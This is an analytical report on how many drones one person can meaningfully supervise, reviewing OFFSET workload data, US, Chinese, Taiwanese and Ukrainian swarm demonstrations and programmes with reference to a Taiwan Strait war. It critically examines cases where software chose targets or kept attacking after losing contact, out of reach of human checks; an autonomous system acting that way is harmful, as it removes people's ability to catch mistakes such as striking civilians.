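The highest overload rate occurred in a hotel conference room, where the commander had 26 simulated vehicles. That evening the same commander had up to 93 and showed no overload. This could mean that the number of vehicles matters less than what the commander has to do with them, or that the score is unreliable. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes. The shift with the highest average sensor score had the lowest average self-rating, so nearly a fifth of all the overload in the study comes from an hour that the commander seems to have found easy.

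On 16 November, distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted every working vehicle out at once and as much activity as possible. The second commander launched a plan with eight tactics at 10:00, and many of the vehicles blocked one another. Normally a commander would wait for the vehicles to clear the jams on their own, but with visitors watching, this one began issuing orders within minutes to clear them and get more vehicles moving.

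During the visit, 70 of 432 estimates (16.2 per cent) showed overload, compared with 57 of 1,216 (4.7 per cent) afterwards. The rush shows what happens when a commander cannot wait for the software to solve a problem, as would often happen in an attack on an invasion fleet. But the commander also reported very high stress, which inflates the score. The extra orders and the audience came at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects.

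The day's highest score and longest overload both occurred when the commander was struggling to understand what had already happened. The highest score, at 10:07, came as the commander tried to find out which vehicles were still blocked and whether those flying home had finished their work or had been disabled. The longest overload came after the visitors had left and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, as the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed batteries.

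Adams said in the Oregon State University interview that overload typically lasted three to five minutes, and that both commanders had told her they never felt unable to continue. In the paper, though, one of them reported feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles. Short overloads may be tolerable in a survey of a town, where a building can still be inspected five minutes later. But in the earlier example of an approaching convoy, 40 drones requested approval within two minutes, and an overload of three and a half minutes could cover all of those requests.

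### A shift with high wind and failing radios

The next day's midday shift was closer to wartime conditions, although the disruption came from wind and network failures, not an enemy. Gusts reached 28 miles per hour, stronger than the team had flown in before. The vehicles relied on a cellular network with a base station, which failed repeatedly in the first 90 minutes. Each time the team restarted the network, they also had to restart every vehicle and the dispatcher.

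The study's longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, from 12:44 to 12:48. During that time, the second commander was trying to send orders through a system that kept failing. The team had already switched to 30 simulated vehicles, and no large swarm was in the air.

Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out orders at once, the study's clearest case of one person directing that many. The workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range. But simulated vehicles cannot block one another, and they carried out their orders automatically, while real ones sometimes failed to start.

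The team returned to physical vehicles at 13:30 and launched the plan a minute later. The display did not update, so the commander could not see where the vehicles were. Almost at once, drones of one model began falling, probably because of the wind. Colleagues asked the commander to call the drones back, but no orders could go out until the position data returned four or five minutes later.

During those minutes the commander could neither see what the swarm was doing nor stop it, so two of the four conditions for meaningful supervision failed. An attack boat at 30 knots would cover about four kilometres in that time. The workload score rose, but it might have been normal if the commander had calmly waited for the display to recover, so the score cannot show that a commander has lost control.

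The first commander described a similar problem in an interview after the exercise. Position data had fallen at least half a minute behind, and the team kept giving orders even though it knew the display was wrong. "We were flying blind," he said. An operator in the Strait might not know that the display was out of date, particularly if an enemy were feeding it false positions.

Sharing the work did not clearly solve these problems. On the afternoon of 18 November, the two commanders directed the swarm together, each responsible for half of the area. The first commander's workload estimates stayed normal, and he said that sharing had lowered his workload. The second commander said that sharing had raised theirs, because the two had to talk more and work out who had caused what near the boundary, but the researchers did not measure the second commander's workload during that shift. The network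 also failed again several times.

### What the "Yes!" covers

The paper's introduction answers its title question with "Yes!". *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for engineering and operations, cites the study as showing that one person could supervise 100 robots, although workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Both the figure of 100 and the word "supervise" need qualifying.

On the main days of data collection, a lone commander usually had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles. The briefing for the midday shift on 17 November listed 118, but the commander sent out only two of them, as a test, before the network failures led the team to switch to simulated vehicles. The team later restarted with 81 physical vehicles. In the other shifts with a lone commander, the total passed 100 only when the team added simulated vehicles. On 16 November, the commander sent out 74 different physical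 vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total rose to 103 after simulated ones joined. These counts are cumulative, so fewer vehicles were active at any one moment. The largest physical swarm in the study, with 140 vehicles in the launch zone, had two commanders. None of the three shifts that Adams and colleagues describe in detail shows one person directing 100 physical vehicles at once. No shift in their list matches the 130 that Raytheon reported, but the team also flew shifts that the study does not cover.

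Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders were working, but whether the commanders were supervising depends on what they understood and could prevent. A commander can work at a comfortable pace and still miss the machines' mistakes. Adams and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or count how many wrong actions the commanders noticed or missed, and they report no test in which a commander had to approve or reject a strike. They write that the commanders completed their missions, but give no figures for targets found or objectives met.

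Identifying targets was also much easier than it would be in war, because printed square markers, similar to QR codes, stood for enemies, civilians, bombs and buildings. A vehicle's camera read the code, and software looked up its meaning. Some markers came with Bluetooth devices, which let a "bomb" disable a robot that came too close, or let a robot with the right equipment disable the bomb. According to Taranta and colleagues, the organisers put out 1,901 different markers at Fort Campbell. Some had an inner code, readable only at close range, that showed whether a person was hostile or friendly.

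In the trials, a correctly read marker needed no interpretation. In the Strait, software would have to recognise a ferry from its shape, heat or radio signals, and would sometimes be wrong. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognition without markers could produce false identifications or require the display to show the software's confidence, and that either might increase the commander's workload.

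At earlier exercises, the team had tried having commanders check doubtful labels against live video, but found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, the network could carry few of them, and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings there was no connection. In a real battle, a commander with the same equipment would often have to judge a target from the software's label alone.

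The organisers could have used the markers for a good test of supervision. They knew what each marker stood for, so they could have given the software a few wrong labels, such as a civilian listed as an enemy, and counted how many of the resulting mistakes the commander stopped in time. Repeating the test with 20, 50 and 100 vehicles would have shown whether commanders caught fewer mistakes as the swarm grew.

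OFFSET still showed that an expert with a prepared plan and a large crew could launch dozens of real vehicles within minutes and keep them working for shifts of up to three and a half hours. That result would not have been expected from the older laboratory studies, in which people reached their limits with between one and twelve vehicles.

### Does the number of vehicles matter?

Adams was not surprised by the result. She argues that the number of vehicles matters much less than how well they operate without help. One person can supervise many more vehicles if each can recover from unexpected events and go more than ten minutes without human attention. In the fan-out formula, this corresponds to a very long neglect time.

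Details of the OFFSET shifts support her. Starting a prepared plan barely changed a commander's workload, even though it sent out dozens of vehicles. Workload rose while the commander put together a new tactic and dropped once the order went out. It rose most clearly when the commander had to choose vehicles one by one, find out what had gone wrong or deal with network problems. Swarm size adds to workload indirectly, because a larger swarm produces more blocked, disabled and missing vehicles, and someone has to deal with those that the software cannot help.

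Adams later tested the idea with Wing, a drone delivery company. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), pilots used Wing's display to supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas. Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions, the first with a target of 25 to 30 drones in flight and the second with 80 to 100. In each session, crewed aircraft entered the area twice, once alone and once as a pair, and the weather turned bad near the end. The pilots had to notice these events and pause the drones if necessary.

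This study filled two of the gaps OFFSET had left. The researchers used eye trackers to measure where the pilots looked, and they tested situation awareness with questions such as which nearby aircraft was behaving most erratically and whether the pilot expected to change the system's status within three minutes. Awareness was good to very good in all conditions, and overall workload did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse.

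That conclusion is too strong for the study's design. Every pilot flew the larger fleet second, so practice could have hidden some of the added difficulty. The eye-tracking data for the larger fleet came from six pilots, too few to reliably detect a real difference. The researchers also chose conditions they expected to have little effect, and planned a second phase to look for factors that do affect pilots.

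The task itself explains much of the result. Both fleets faced the same kinds of event: one crewed aircraft, then two, then bad weather. Tripling the drones did not triple the problems that needed a pilot, and the pilot could respond to the bad weather by pausing all operations. Under those conditions, workload should stay about the same. Even so, according to *GURU*, American civil rules still require a waiver for one person to fly more than one small drone at a time.

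Each additional armed drone over the Strait could add to the commander's work by finding another ship to judge. Pausing would also be more dangerous, because an unsure delivery pilot who pauses the fleet risks little more than late parcels, while a swarm commander who paused a hundred attack boats within range of an invasion fleet's guns could lose them all.

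## Military demonstrations and claims of one person controlling many drones

OFFSET is unusual among swarm demonstrations because Adams and colleagues reported how hard the commanders worked and what went wrong. Most other claims that one person controlled many drones come from press releases, short videos and state television. These sources usually give the number of drones but seldom explain what the person had to decide.

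### Earlier trials

In August 2015 the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, flew 50 small aircraft at once. *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (Hunsaker, 2015) describes two groups of 25 that performed basic follow-the-leader behaviours and exchanged information wirelessly. Timothy Chung, a professor at the school who later managed OFFSET for DARPA, said that two operators managed the aircraft's behaviour and health, which gives an operator-to-drone ratio of 1:25.

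Within a month, the press had doubled the ratio from 25 drones per person to 50 by mistakenly leaving out one of the two operators. Leswing (2015), in *Watch a swarm of 50 military drones controlled by a single person*, wrote that the school believed it had set a record for the most drones controlled by one pilot.

In October 2016, a Pentagon project called Perdix flew an even larger swarm, using three fighter jets to release 103 very small drones over China Lake, California. The drones flew in formation and made decisions as a group. The Pentagon presented the flight as a test of coordination between machines, so it is poor evidence of what an operator could follow or correct.

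DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme tested how drones behave when they lose contact with their operator. In trials in Arizona in early 2019, a mission commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft, which searched for targets protected by simulated air defences. When communications failed, the aircraft kept to the commander's plan and divided the work among themselves.

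A force in the Strait would want the same ability under jamming. But while the link was down, nobody could see what CODE's aircraft were about to do or stop them, so nobody was supervising them under the working test. A ratio of one commander to thirty aircraft would apply only while the link worked.

### Chinese claims of 200 and 96 drones

In January 2026, Chinese state broadcaster CCTV claimed a much higher ratio, saying that "even a single person can control" more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles. The broadcast covered a swarm test by the National University of Defence Technology, which is part of China's armed forces. NDTV reported the claim, based on the South China Morning Post's coverage.

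That sentence describes what one person can do, but does not report that one person did it. The footage showed several researchers watching the drones' status on a screen, and NDTV's report does not give the number of drones in the test. The number alone is believable, since one user in OFFSET directed 174 vehicles. But the broadcast contains no evidence that the person in charge could have recognised a mistake among 200 drones, each of which could reportedly switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack.

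Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that in tests amid electromagnetic interference, drones with the team's anti-jamming algorithm could still plan their routes and search an area together. The drones can do this alone, so the result leaves open whether the operator still received their reports and could call them back.

On 25 March, CCTV showed another system, called Atlas. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, one command vehicle can manage up to 96 drones, and each launch vehicle carries 48. The figure of 96 equals the load of two launchers, so it may reflect the vehicles' capacity rather than a study of how many drones an operator can control. The launchers and a support vehicle, which handles maintenance and supplies, presumably need crews too, so even if one person gives all the orders, the unit has far fewer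 than 96 drones per person.

The broadcast included a demonstration with three similar-looking targets. Atlas reportedly coordinated the reconnaissance, identified the command vehicle, opened a launcher and sent drones to attack. The software therefore chose the target, which is the decision that matters most for supervision, and SlashGear's account does not mention anyone checking that choice. In a Taiwan Strait war, the software might have to tell a ferry from two similar troop transports. One correct choice among three targets is not strong evidence that it can recognize targets well, because a random guess would be right a third of the time.

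CCTV compared the operator to someone flying 100 kites on a single string. The comparison works if all the drones attack one target that the operator has already approved. If each of the 96 drones found its own target, and the operator took 15 seconds to approve each one, as in the earlier examples, the approvals would take 24 minutes.

Everything public about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts with links to the state, as SlashGear points out, and nobody outside China has verified it. The January claim comes from the same state broadcaster. China has a reason to exaggerate, because others might be less willing to defend Taiwan if they believed China could launch huge swarms with few people. It could also be deliberately understating its abilities, so the broadcasts are better evidence of its ambitions than of what its operators can do.

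### Three drones with live warheads

American forces have tested a much lower ratio with live weapons. In February 2026 the Polish technology site Chip.pl described a Pentagon video in which one soldier supervised three small attack drones as they struck three separate targets at the same time. The soldier gave general orders and did not steer the drones. Each drone ran Auterion's Nemyx software, which the drones used to communicate and organise the attack according to set priorities. Chip.pl says this was probably the first documented attack with live munitions by several drones under one person's control.

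It was probably the swarm demonstration at Camp Blanding in Florida on 8 January, where a drone blew up an inflatable tank. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) shows a picture of the explosion and mentions an exercise that officials called the first attack of its kind on American soil.

One person could plausibly have supervised this attack properly, since checking all three targets at 15 seconds each would take 45 seconds. But neither account shows whether the soldier checked the targets or whether the drones needed permission to strike. An inflatable tank on a firing range is also easy to judge, because the operator does not have to rule out a civilian vehicle.

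The ratio of 1:3 is lower than most of the limits in the older laboratory studies, but the willingness to arm the drones was new. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said that the customer trusted the system enough to put live warheads on drones that the operator did not directly control, and called this a historic level of trust. A record of the software's mistakes over many attacks would be better evidence of its reliability than the customer's trust.

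If a Nemyx drone loses contact with its operator, it keeps trying to complete its task, according to Chip.pl. This makes the attack harder to stop by jamming, but a soldier who notices a mistake after the link fails cannot correct it. Drones that broke off whenever they lost contact would avoid this problem, but Chinese forces could then stop an entire attack by jamming the link. The better design may differ between a drone hunting warships in open water and one near a ferry route.

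The test is part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon initiative that aims to have tested swarms ready to hand over to units within 90 days. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued the call for proposals, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), which acknowledges that the United States lacks both the inventory and the doctrine to use cheap robotic systems in coordinated masses. Companies had to show at least four aircraft operating at once, and the swarms had to cope with poor or interrupted communications. The call refers to "meaningful human command" but contains no operator-to-drone ratio.

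DefenseScoop adds that the Pentagon wanted "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm, and the ability to change the software's confidence threshold for classifying a target during a mission. Such a setting would be convenient because one adjustment applies to the whole swarm, but a careless adjustment could therefore do widespread harm. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent, and the software labels ten ferries "troop transport" with confidence between 60 and 80 per cent. An operator who lowered the threshold to 60 because too many real transports were escaping would add all ten ferries to the target list without looking at any of them.

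### Companies' claims about mixed fleets

The company Swarm Aero (2026) announced in June that one operator had used its software, Legion, to command a mix of air and sea vehicles at FLEX, a US Navy experiment in Key West, Florida. The demonstration took place at sea, so it was closer to what a war in the Strait would involve. The operator took the vehicles through a complete attack, from finding a target to assessing the damage. The vehicles ranged from large, expensive aircraft to expendable ones.

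The number of vehicles one person commanded is unclear. The company's chief executive describes a single operator commanding dozens of assets, while the list of results includes "control and monitoring" of seven platforms and dozens of sensors. Seven platforms could mean seven vehicles or seven types of vehicle, and the operator may have only monitored some of them. The safest reading is that one person had seven platforms and their sensors on one display and could command at least some of the platforms.

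Swarm Aero also reports that all three live-fire shots hit. Three hits are too few to show the weapons were reliable, since a system that missed half the time would still hit all three one time in eight. Hits also measure the weapon and its guidance more than the operator. A drone that hit the wrong boat would count as a success unless someone recorded whether the target was correct.

The same announcement claims that people can learn to run full missions with Legion after a few hours. It also reports that several users worked together, some on ships and some ashore. Shared control may be the more useful result for the Strait, because a second operator could take over half of the vehicles when requests arrive at the same time. But handing over a vehicle takes time and attention, and OFFSET's two commanders disagreed on whether sharing a swarm made the job easier. The announcement doesn't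 report handover times or workload.

Other companies claim larger numbers with less evidence. L3Harris, an American defence company, told Janes that its AMORPHOUS software could coordinate thousands of autonomous systems and that it aimed to have very few operators control them. This is a statement of intent, and software could coordinate thousands of vehicles without anyone understanding what they are doing. *GURU*, a paper from another company, reports that the company's software coordinated teams of 200 simulated aircraft.

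### Taiwan's simulated fleets

Taiwan's best-documented swarm project is for watching ships, and it has not yet been tested over the sea. The Ocean Affairs Council is developing the system with National Cheng Kung University, according to *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms*, a Tom's Hardware article that relies on the South China Morning Post. The university has simulated two fleets of ten drones flying at the same time. The drones follow a leader, avoid obstacles and stay at least 100 feet apart. The next stage will connect real hardware to the simulation, build a prototype and test drones over the sea in different weather.

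The council wants the system for the coast guard, which patrols around 24 undersea cables and monitors nearly 100 boats linked to China. Drones could follow more of these boats than ships can. Surveillance also gives an operator more time than an attack does. If a drone mistakes a fishing boat for a vessel tampering with a cable, the coast guard can check again before acting.

The project's stated aim is for drones to carry out missions without human intervention, and the account gives no operator-to-drone ratio. People would still have to decide what to do about a suspicious ship. They would also have to work in shifts, because one of the project's aircraft, the American V-BAT, can fly for more than 12 hours. An operator on an eight-hour watch would hand over drones mid-search, and the next operator would need to learn what the drones had already found. The simulation of the two fleets tested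 whether drones can coordinate, so it cannot show how well people would handle these decisions and handovers.

### What the accounts leave out

The table compares the recent demonstrations. "Not stated" means that the account named in the last column does not give the information.

| Demonstration | Vehicles | What the operator decided | Live or simulated | Jamming | Support crew | Workload or error data | Who reports it |
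|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese university test | More than 200 claimed | Not stated | Live flights and simulators | Claimed, no details | Not stated | Not stated | Chinese state television, through NDTV |
| Atlas | Up to 96 claimed | Not stated; software reportedly chose the target | Live, shown on video | Not stated | A support vehicle; number of people not stated | Hits shown, no error rate | Chinese state television, through SlashGear |
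| US test with Auterion software | 3 | General orders; approval of each strike not stated | Live, with warheads | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The Pentagon and Auterion, through Chip.pl |
| Legion at FLEX | 7 platforms | The mission plan; approval of each strike not stated | Live, with live fire | Not stated | Not stated | 3 hits out of 3, no workload data | Swarm Aero |
| Taiwan's surveillance fleets | 20 | Not stated | Simulated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Ocean Affairs Council, through Tom's Hardware |

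Counting the whole crew could change the ratios drastically. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, estimates that older military drones can each need 150 to 200 people for sustained operations, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews. Small attack drones need far fewer, but a unit that launched 96 of them would still have to transport, load and arm them. None of the accounts gives the number of people who did this work.

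None of the five accounts includes data on the operator's workload or on how many of the machines' mistakes the operator caught. The organisers may have collected such data and kept it secret, as armed forces have good reason to do. Without it, an outside reader might not be able to tell from a video whether the operator checked every target or could only watch.

Public demonstrations also overstate success, because the people who run them choose which ones to publicise. A company that tried an attack five times and succeeded once could release a truthful video of the one success. OFFSET's published record includes falling drones, a failing network and a display that stopped updating. A two-minute video or press release that includes no such problems is weak evidence that none occurred.

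### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

A Pentagon contest could provide better evidence because it tests operator workload, among other things. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator prize challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into orders for a fleet of different vehicles (DIU, 2026).

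Companies had until 25 January to enter. The contest is a series of short, increasingly complex rounds called sprints. A company that fails to complete a round is eliminated, and no new company can join after the first round. Companies that perform well can move straight to further contracts. This design filters out software that works only in a simple demonstration. It could also reward companies for finishing each round even if their operators understood less of what the vehicles were doing as the tasks grew harder.

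Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that people should be able to use plain language, instead of clicking through menus, to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* repeats an example of such a command from DIU: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." NextGen Defense reports that the vehicles must stay within limits the operator sets.

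Before a vehicle can move, the software has to identify which ship "that vessel" refers to and resolve any conflict within the order. If the ship's radar can detect the drone at 20 kilometres, the two parts of the order conflict, and the software has to move the drone farther away, accept detection or prompt the commander for a decision. A prompt takes up attention that the software is supposed to save, but without one the commander may not realise that the software has changed the order. This is a minor problem with a single drone, but a commander who gives similar orders to ten groups may have ten such changes under way without noticing.

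Donovan also said that the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". This standard is close to the parts of the working test about seeing and understanding, and it is more demanding than anything in the published accounts of the demonstrations above. Researchers could measure this understanding by pausing a mission and questioning the operator, as Xu and colleagues did with FleetScape.

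It is unclear whether the contest measures how well operators understand what the vehicles are doing. In a November 2026 update, ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different kinds of vehicle. The article mentions awareness of the vehicles' actions as a purpose of the software, but not as one of those two criteria. Software can reduce workload by hiding information, so the commander in the earlier example, who saw thirty boats as a single symbol, might have felt comfortable while knowing less.

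The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the contest ends, and none are known to be public yet. Useful results would include the number of vehicles in each test, how long the test lasted, how hard the operators worked and what they failed to notice. A list of winners would show only that some companies satisfied the evaluators.

### What American purchasing programmes require

Some companies claim that the Pentagon already requires one person to control several drones in its Drone Dominance Program, four competitions through which it intends to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027. Swarm Defense (2026), a Detroit company that sells swarm software, announced that Phases III and IV "explicitly require operators to control multiple drones simultaneously" and called such control mandatory for advancing beyond Phase II.

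The official request for Phase II does not support this. S2MARTS's *Drone Dominance Program* (2026), published through a Pentagon contracting arrangement, lists control of several drones by one operator under "Force Multiplication", one of four areas of particular interest, but states that these features "are not mandatory requirements". Its Phase III outline mentions unscripted combat scenarios, jamming and links to other battlefield systems, and its Phase IV outline focuses on rapid improvement alongside mass production. Neither outline requires one person to control several drones, though the document notes that the details may change.

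The Pentagon could still have made control of several drones mandatory later. It issued the Phase III request on 28 September 2026, seven months after Swarm Defense made its claim. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the official contracting page, says the request covers deep strikes and close-quarters fighting, with more complex missions and requirements for fitting warheads. This summary does not mention control of several drones, but it may omit some requirements.

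Swarm Defense quotes a requirement for a "more than one-to-one relationship between drone and operators" but does not name the source document. A company that sells swarm software benefits if buyers and investors think every competitor will need such software.

Phase II rewards companies whose drones need less attention, though it doesn't require swarm control. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* reports that features that reduce the demands on operators, including control of several drones by one person, would provide "a meaningful performance advantage". In the final event, military operators fly the drones amid jamming after about three days of training, and the evaluation gives heavy weight to their mental load. These conditions are better for learning about supervision than a company's own demonstration. However, the government publishes only a leaderboard, not its scoring method,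 so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone controlled several drones well.

The request also suggests that controlling several drones at once can reduce the operator's mental load. This is true compared with flying the same number by hand, but doubtful compared with supervising fewer drones through the same software, since FleetScape's pilots reported more work as the fleet grew.

The 1:20 figure in the same document is a ratio of equipment to drones, not operators to drones. Companies must deliver one set of reusable ground equipment, such as controllers and radios, for every 20 expendable drones. One operator could use that set to steer all 20 drones to their targets one at a time, and the operator-to-drone ratio would then be 1:1 throughout.

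These drones would play a limited part in a war over Taiwan. The long-range type has to reach targets 5 to 20 kilometres away, far too short a range to cross the Strait. Troops on the island could use them against landing craft close to shore, but would probably have less time to watch a screen than an operator in a command post.

### Why light shows are a poor guide

Swarm Defense, which grew out of a drone light show company, claims that its software lets one operator control thousands of drones without collisions. The claim is plausible for a light show, and this ability also has military value. OFFSET's vehicles often blocked one another, so software that could launch a large fleet and keep its vehicles apart would have saved the commanders some work.

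A light show needs very little supervision because its designers make almost all the decisions beforehand. Tempest Droneworx's *New Air Traffic Control*, a company report on the US aviation regulator's website, explains that the software gives each drone a preprogrammed mission worked out in a simulation. The shows take place in very small areas, and the drones cannot adjust by themselves to a danger that appears during the flight. Swarm Defense says its own software adjusts flight paths in real time, so its drones may be more flexible, but they still follow a design that people made for a known place and time.

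The operator of such a show may satisfy the working test for meaningful supervision. The operator knows from the script what will happen next, can see any departure from it as a gap in the picture, and can end the show if something goes wrong. Adding another thousand drones changes none of this, which is why the ratio can rise so high. The same operator could not supervise drones searching for ships in this way, because no script could list which ships they would find.

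An enemy also has no reason to interfere with a light show, and losing a drone only leaves one light missing from the display. If an attack drone goes missing, Chinese defences may have found the route the others are taking. The commander would have to decide whether to reroute the rest while also deciding what to do about the targets they had found.

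## What has been observed in war: drone crews in Ukraine and Patriot crews in Iraq

Combat in Ukraine and Iraq provides evidence that is unavailable from demonstrations. Ukraine's drone units show how many people it takes to keep drones flying and attacking under fire. The US Army's Patriot missile crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how people supervised a largely automatic weapon in battle. The Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, and the subsequent inquiries produced a much fuller record of what the operators saw and did than any drone unit has published.

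### Crew sizes in Ukraine

Even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article republished by The Straits Times in 2026. The operator-to-drone ratio in such a crew is 1:1, but up to five other people support the operator.

Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company founded in 2023, wants to reduce the size of drone crews. Its co-founder Serhii Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that its software had cut the number of people on a mission from nine to three: a mission planner, a navigator and a drone operator. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported the same figures from a Ukrainian officer whose unit uses the software.

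The officer's unit usually flies three drones at a time, one to scout and two to attack. The attackers are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The officer said other units had flown up to eight drones together and tests had reached 25. The Economist article, from the following year, still describes one scout and two bombers in combat and 25 drones in tests.

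The typical ratio in combat is therefore 1:3, and the highest the officer reported is 1:8. Swarmer's own figures are higher. DroneXL's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Startup Swarmer Raises $17.9M In Record Defense Tech Funding* (2025) reports that one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, but that actual use involves fewer. The newsletter item *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* gives 690 drones as the design limit of the software, not of its operator, and mentions preparations for a test with 100.

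The ratio is less impressive when the whole crew is counted, since three people with three drones is one person per drone. The saving is still large. If the older nine-person arrangement flew the same three-drone mission, it needed three people per drone.

The company's mission totals are a poor guide to its experience with swarms. Kupriienko told Defense One that front-line users had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software. The Wall Street Journal reported just over a hundred swarm operations, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Changed Warfare Forever With AI-Guided Attack Drone Swarms*. If both counts are right, about one operation in 700 involved a swarm, and the rest presumably used the software for single drones. Ukraine's Arms Monitor has since reported more than 100,000 missions, again without saying how many involved swarms.

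Analysts cited by the Journal called these attacks the first known routine use of swarm technology in war. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Both can be true, because a hundred or so attacks by three drones each are a tiny part of the war. Ukraine has some 1.5 million drones, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

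A large attack does not require a high ratio either. Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front on 13 March 2026, and the Economist article suggests that swarms may have played a role. But 50 crews each launching one drone an hour would launch 400 in eight hours at a ratio of 1:1.

### What the operator still decides

In a Swarmer attack, the operator marks out an area to search. The scout finds a target and plots a route, and the software works out when each bomber will drop its load. Accounts differ on the operator's role between those steps. Ukrainska Pravda writes that the operator commands the drones to attack once they locate the target. This could mean a new order given after looking at the target, or a standing order given before anyone has seen it. *Ukraine experiments with small groups* states more clearly that the operator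 orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video and can abort the mission. Swarmer also says that humans approve strikes, according to Straight Arrow News.

If that description is right, Swarmer's operators work by consent, supervise a single group of drones and can see a picture of the target. An operator in that position could meet all four conditions for meaningful supervision. A trench on the front line is also easier to judge than a ship among ferries. The operator does not control the timing of each drop, which matters little over a trench but would matter more over a landing craft with a fishing boat passing behind it.

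Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, automates less of the attack. Its system, Pasika, lets the operator choose places on a map and launch several drones together or one after another. The drones fly there and circle until the operator gives them targets. According to an article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the operator picks the targets personally and can switch to any drone's video or controls.

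Pasika therefore takes over the flight to the battlefield but leaves the attack to the operator. If eight drones are circling and each attack takes the operator a minute, the last drone waits seven minutes, so one operator could not make all eight strike a ship at once, which a defender in the Strait would want to do. Against infantry the delay matters less, because the drones are already overhead when the enemy appears. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud told the Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which drones sent individually might have been too slow to stop. The company claims a three- to fivefold gain in "operational efficiency" over ordinary piloting, which could mean more drones per operator, more hits or shorter missions.

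Russia may have something similar. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, a source in Russia's defence industry told the state news agency TASS that one operator could control several small attack drones by switching between them, steering one while the others flew in a cruise mode. The source also said the technology would shorten operator training by one to two months. These claims are unverified, and the industry has a commercial interest in making them.

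### How jamming changed the operator's part

A pilot who steers an attack drone by video needs the picture until impact. The video often fails in the last stretch of the flight, because jammers tend to be near valuable targets and the drone loses its line of sight to the transmitter as it descends. With automatic terminal guidance, the operator marks the target on the video while the link still works, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Auterion, whose software ran the three-drone test in Florida, has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of kits that can lock on to a target in this way, according to the Economist article.

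With such a kit, the operator makes the final decision earlier. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to arrive. If the link fails during those seconds, the operator can't see someone walk into the drone's path or call the drone off. The operator gives up the last chance to stop an attack in order to turn to the next drone sooner instead of steering to the end. Terminal guidance thus shortens the interaction time and raises the number of drones one person can handle.

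Other responses to jamming keep one pilot occupied with each drone. For example, the Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers are fitting fibre-optic cables to cheaper drones. Radio jamming cannot block a signal in a cable, so the pilot can steer until impact. Cables would probably be too short for most attacks across the Strait.

Drones can also coordinate by sight. Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, according to the Economist article. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next, and a drone that sees the one ahead miss will take over the missed target. But if a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it can go out of turn and lead the drones behind it to follow. An operator without a working link could not correct the mistake.

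Straight Arrow News reports that radio links between the drones in a swarm reduce the risk from jamming, but early missions overloaded the networks. Some Ukrainian analysts told the Economist that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because the mesh networks that drones use to share data are hard to enlarge. If they are right, the low number of drones per operator in Ukraine reflects the limits of radio networks and may have little to do with how many drones a person could supervise.

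### Ukrainian crews and Taiwan's fleet

Ukraine's crew sizes are more useful for estimating how many people Taiwan might need. The table applies them to the 10,500 active vehicles in the earlier illustration. This assumes that the crew of three could also handle larger swarms, which nobody has shown.

| Arrangement | Drones | People | People needed for 10,500 active drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single drone with the largest crew | 1 | 6 | 63,000 |
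| Mission without swarm software | 3 | 9 | 31,500 |
| Usual Swarmer mission | 3 | 3 | 10,500 |
| Largest swarm reported in combat | 8 | 3 | About 3,940 |
| Largest swarm tested | 25 | 3 | 1,260 |

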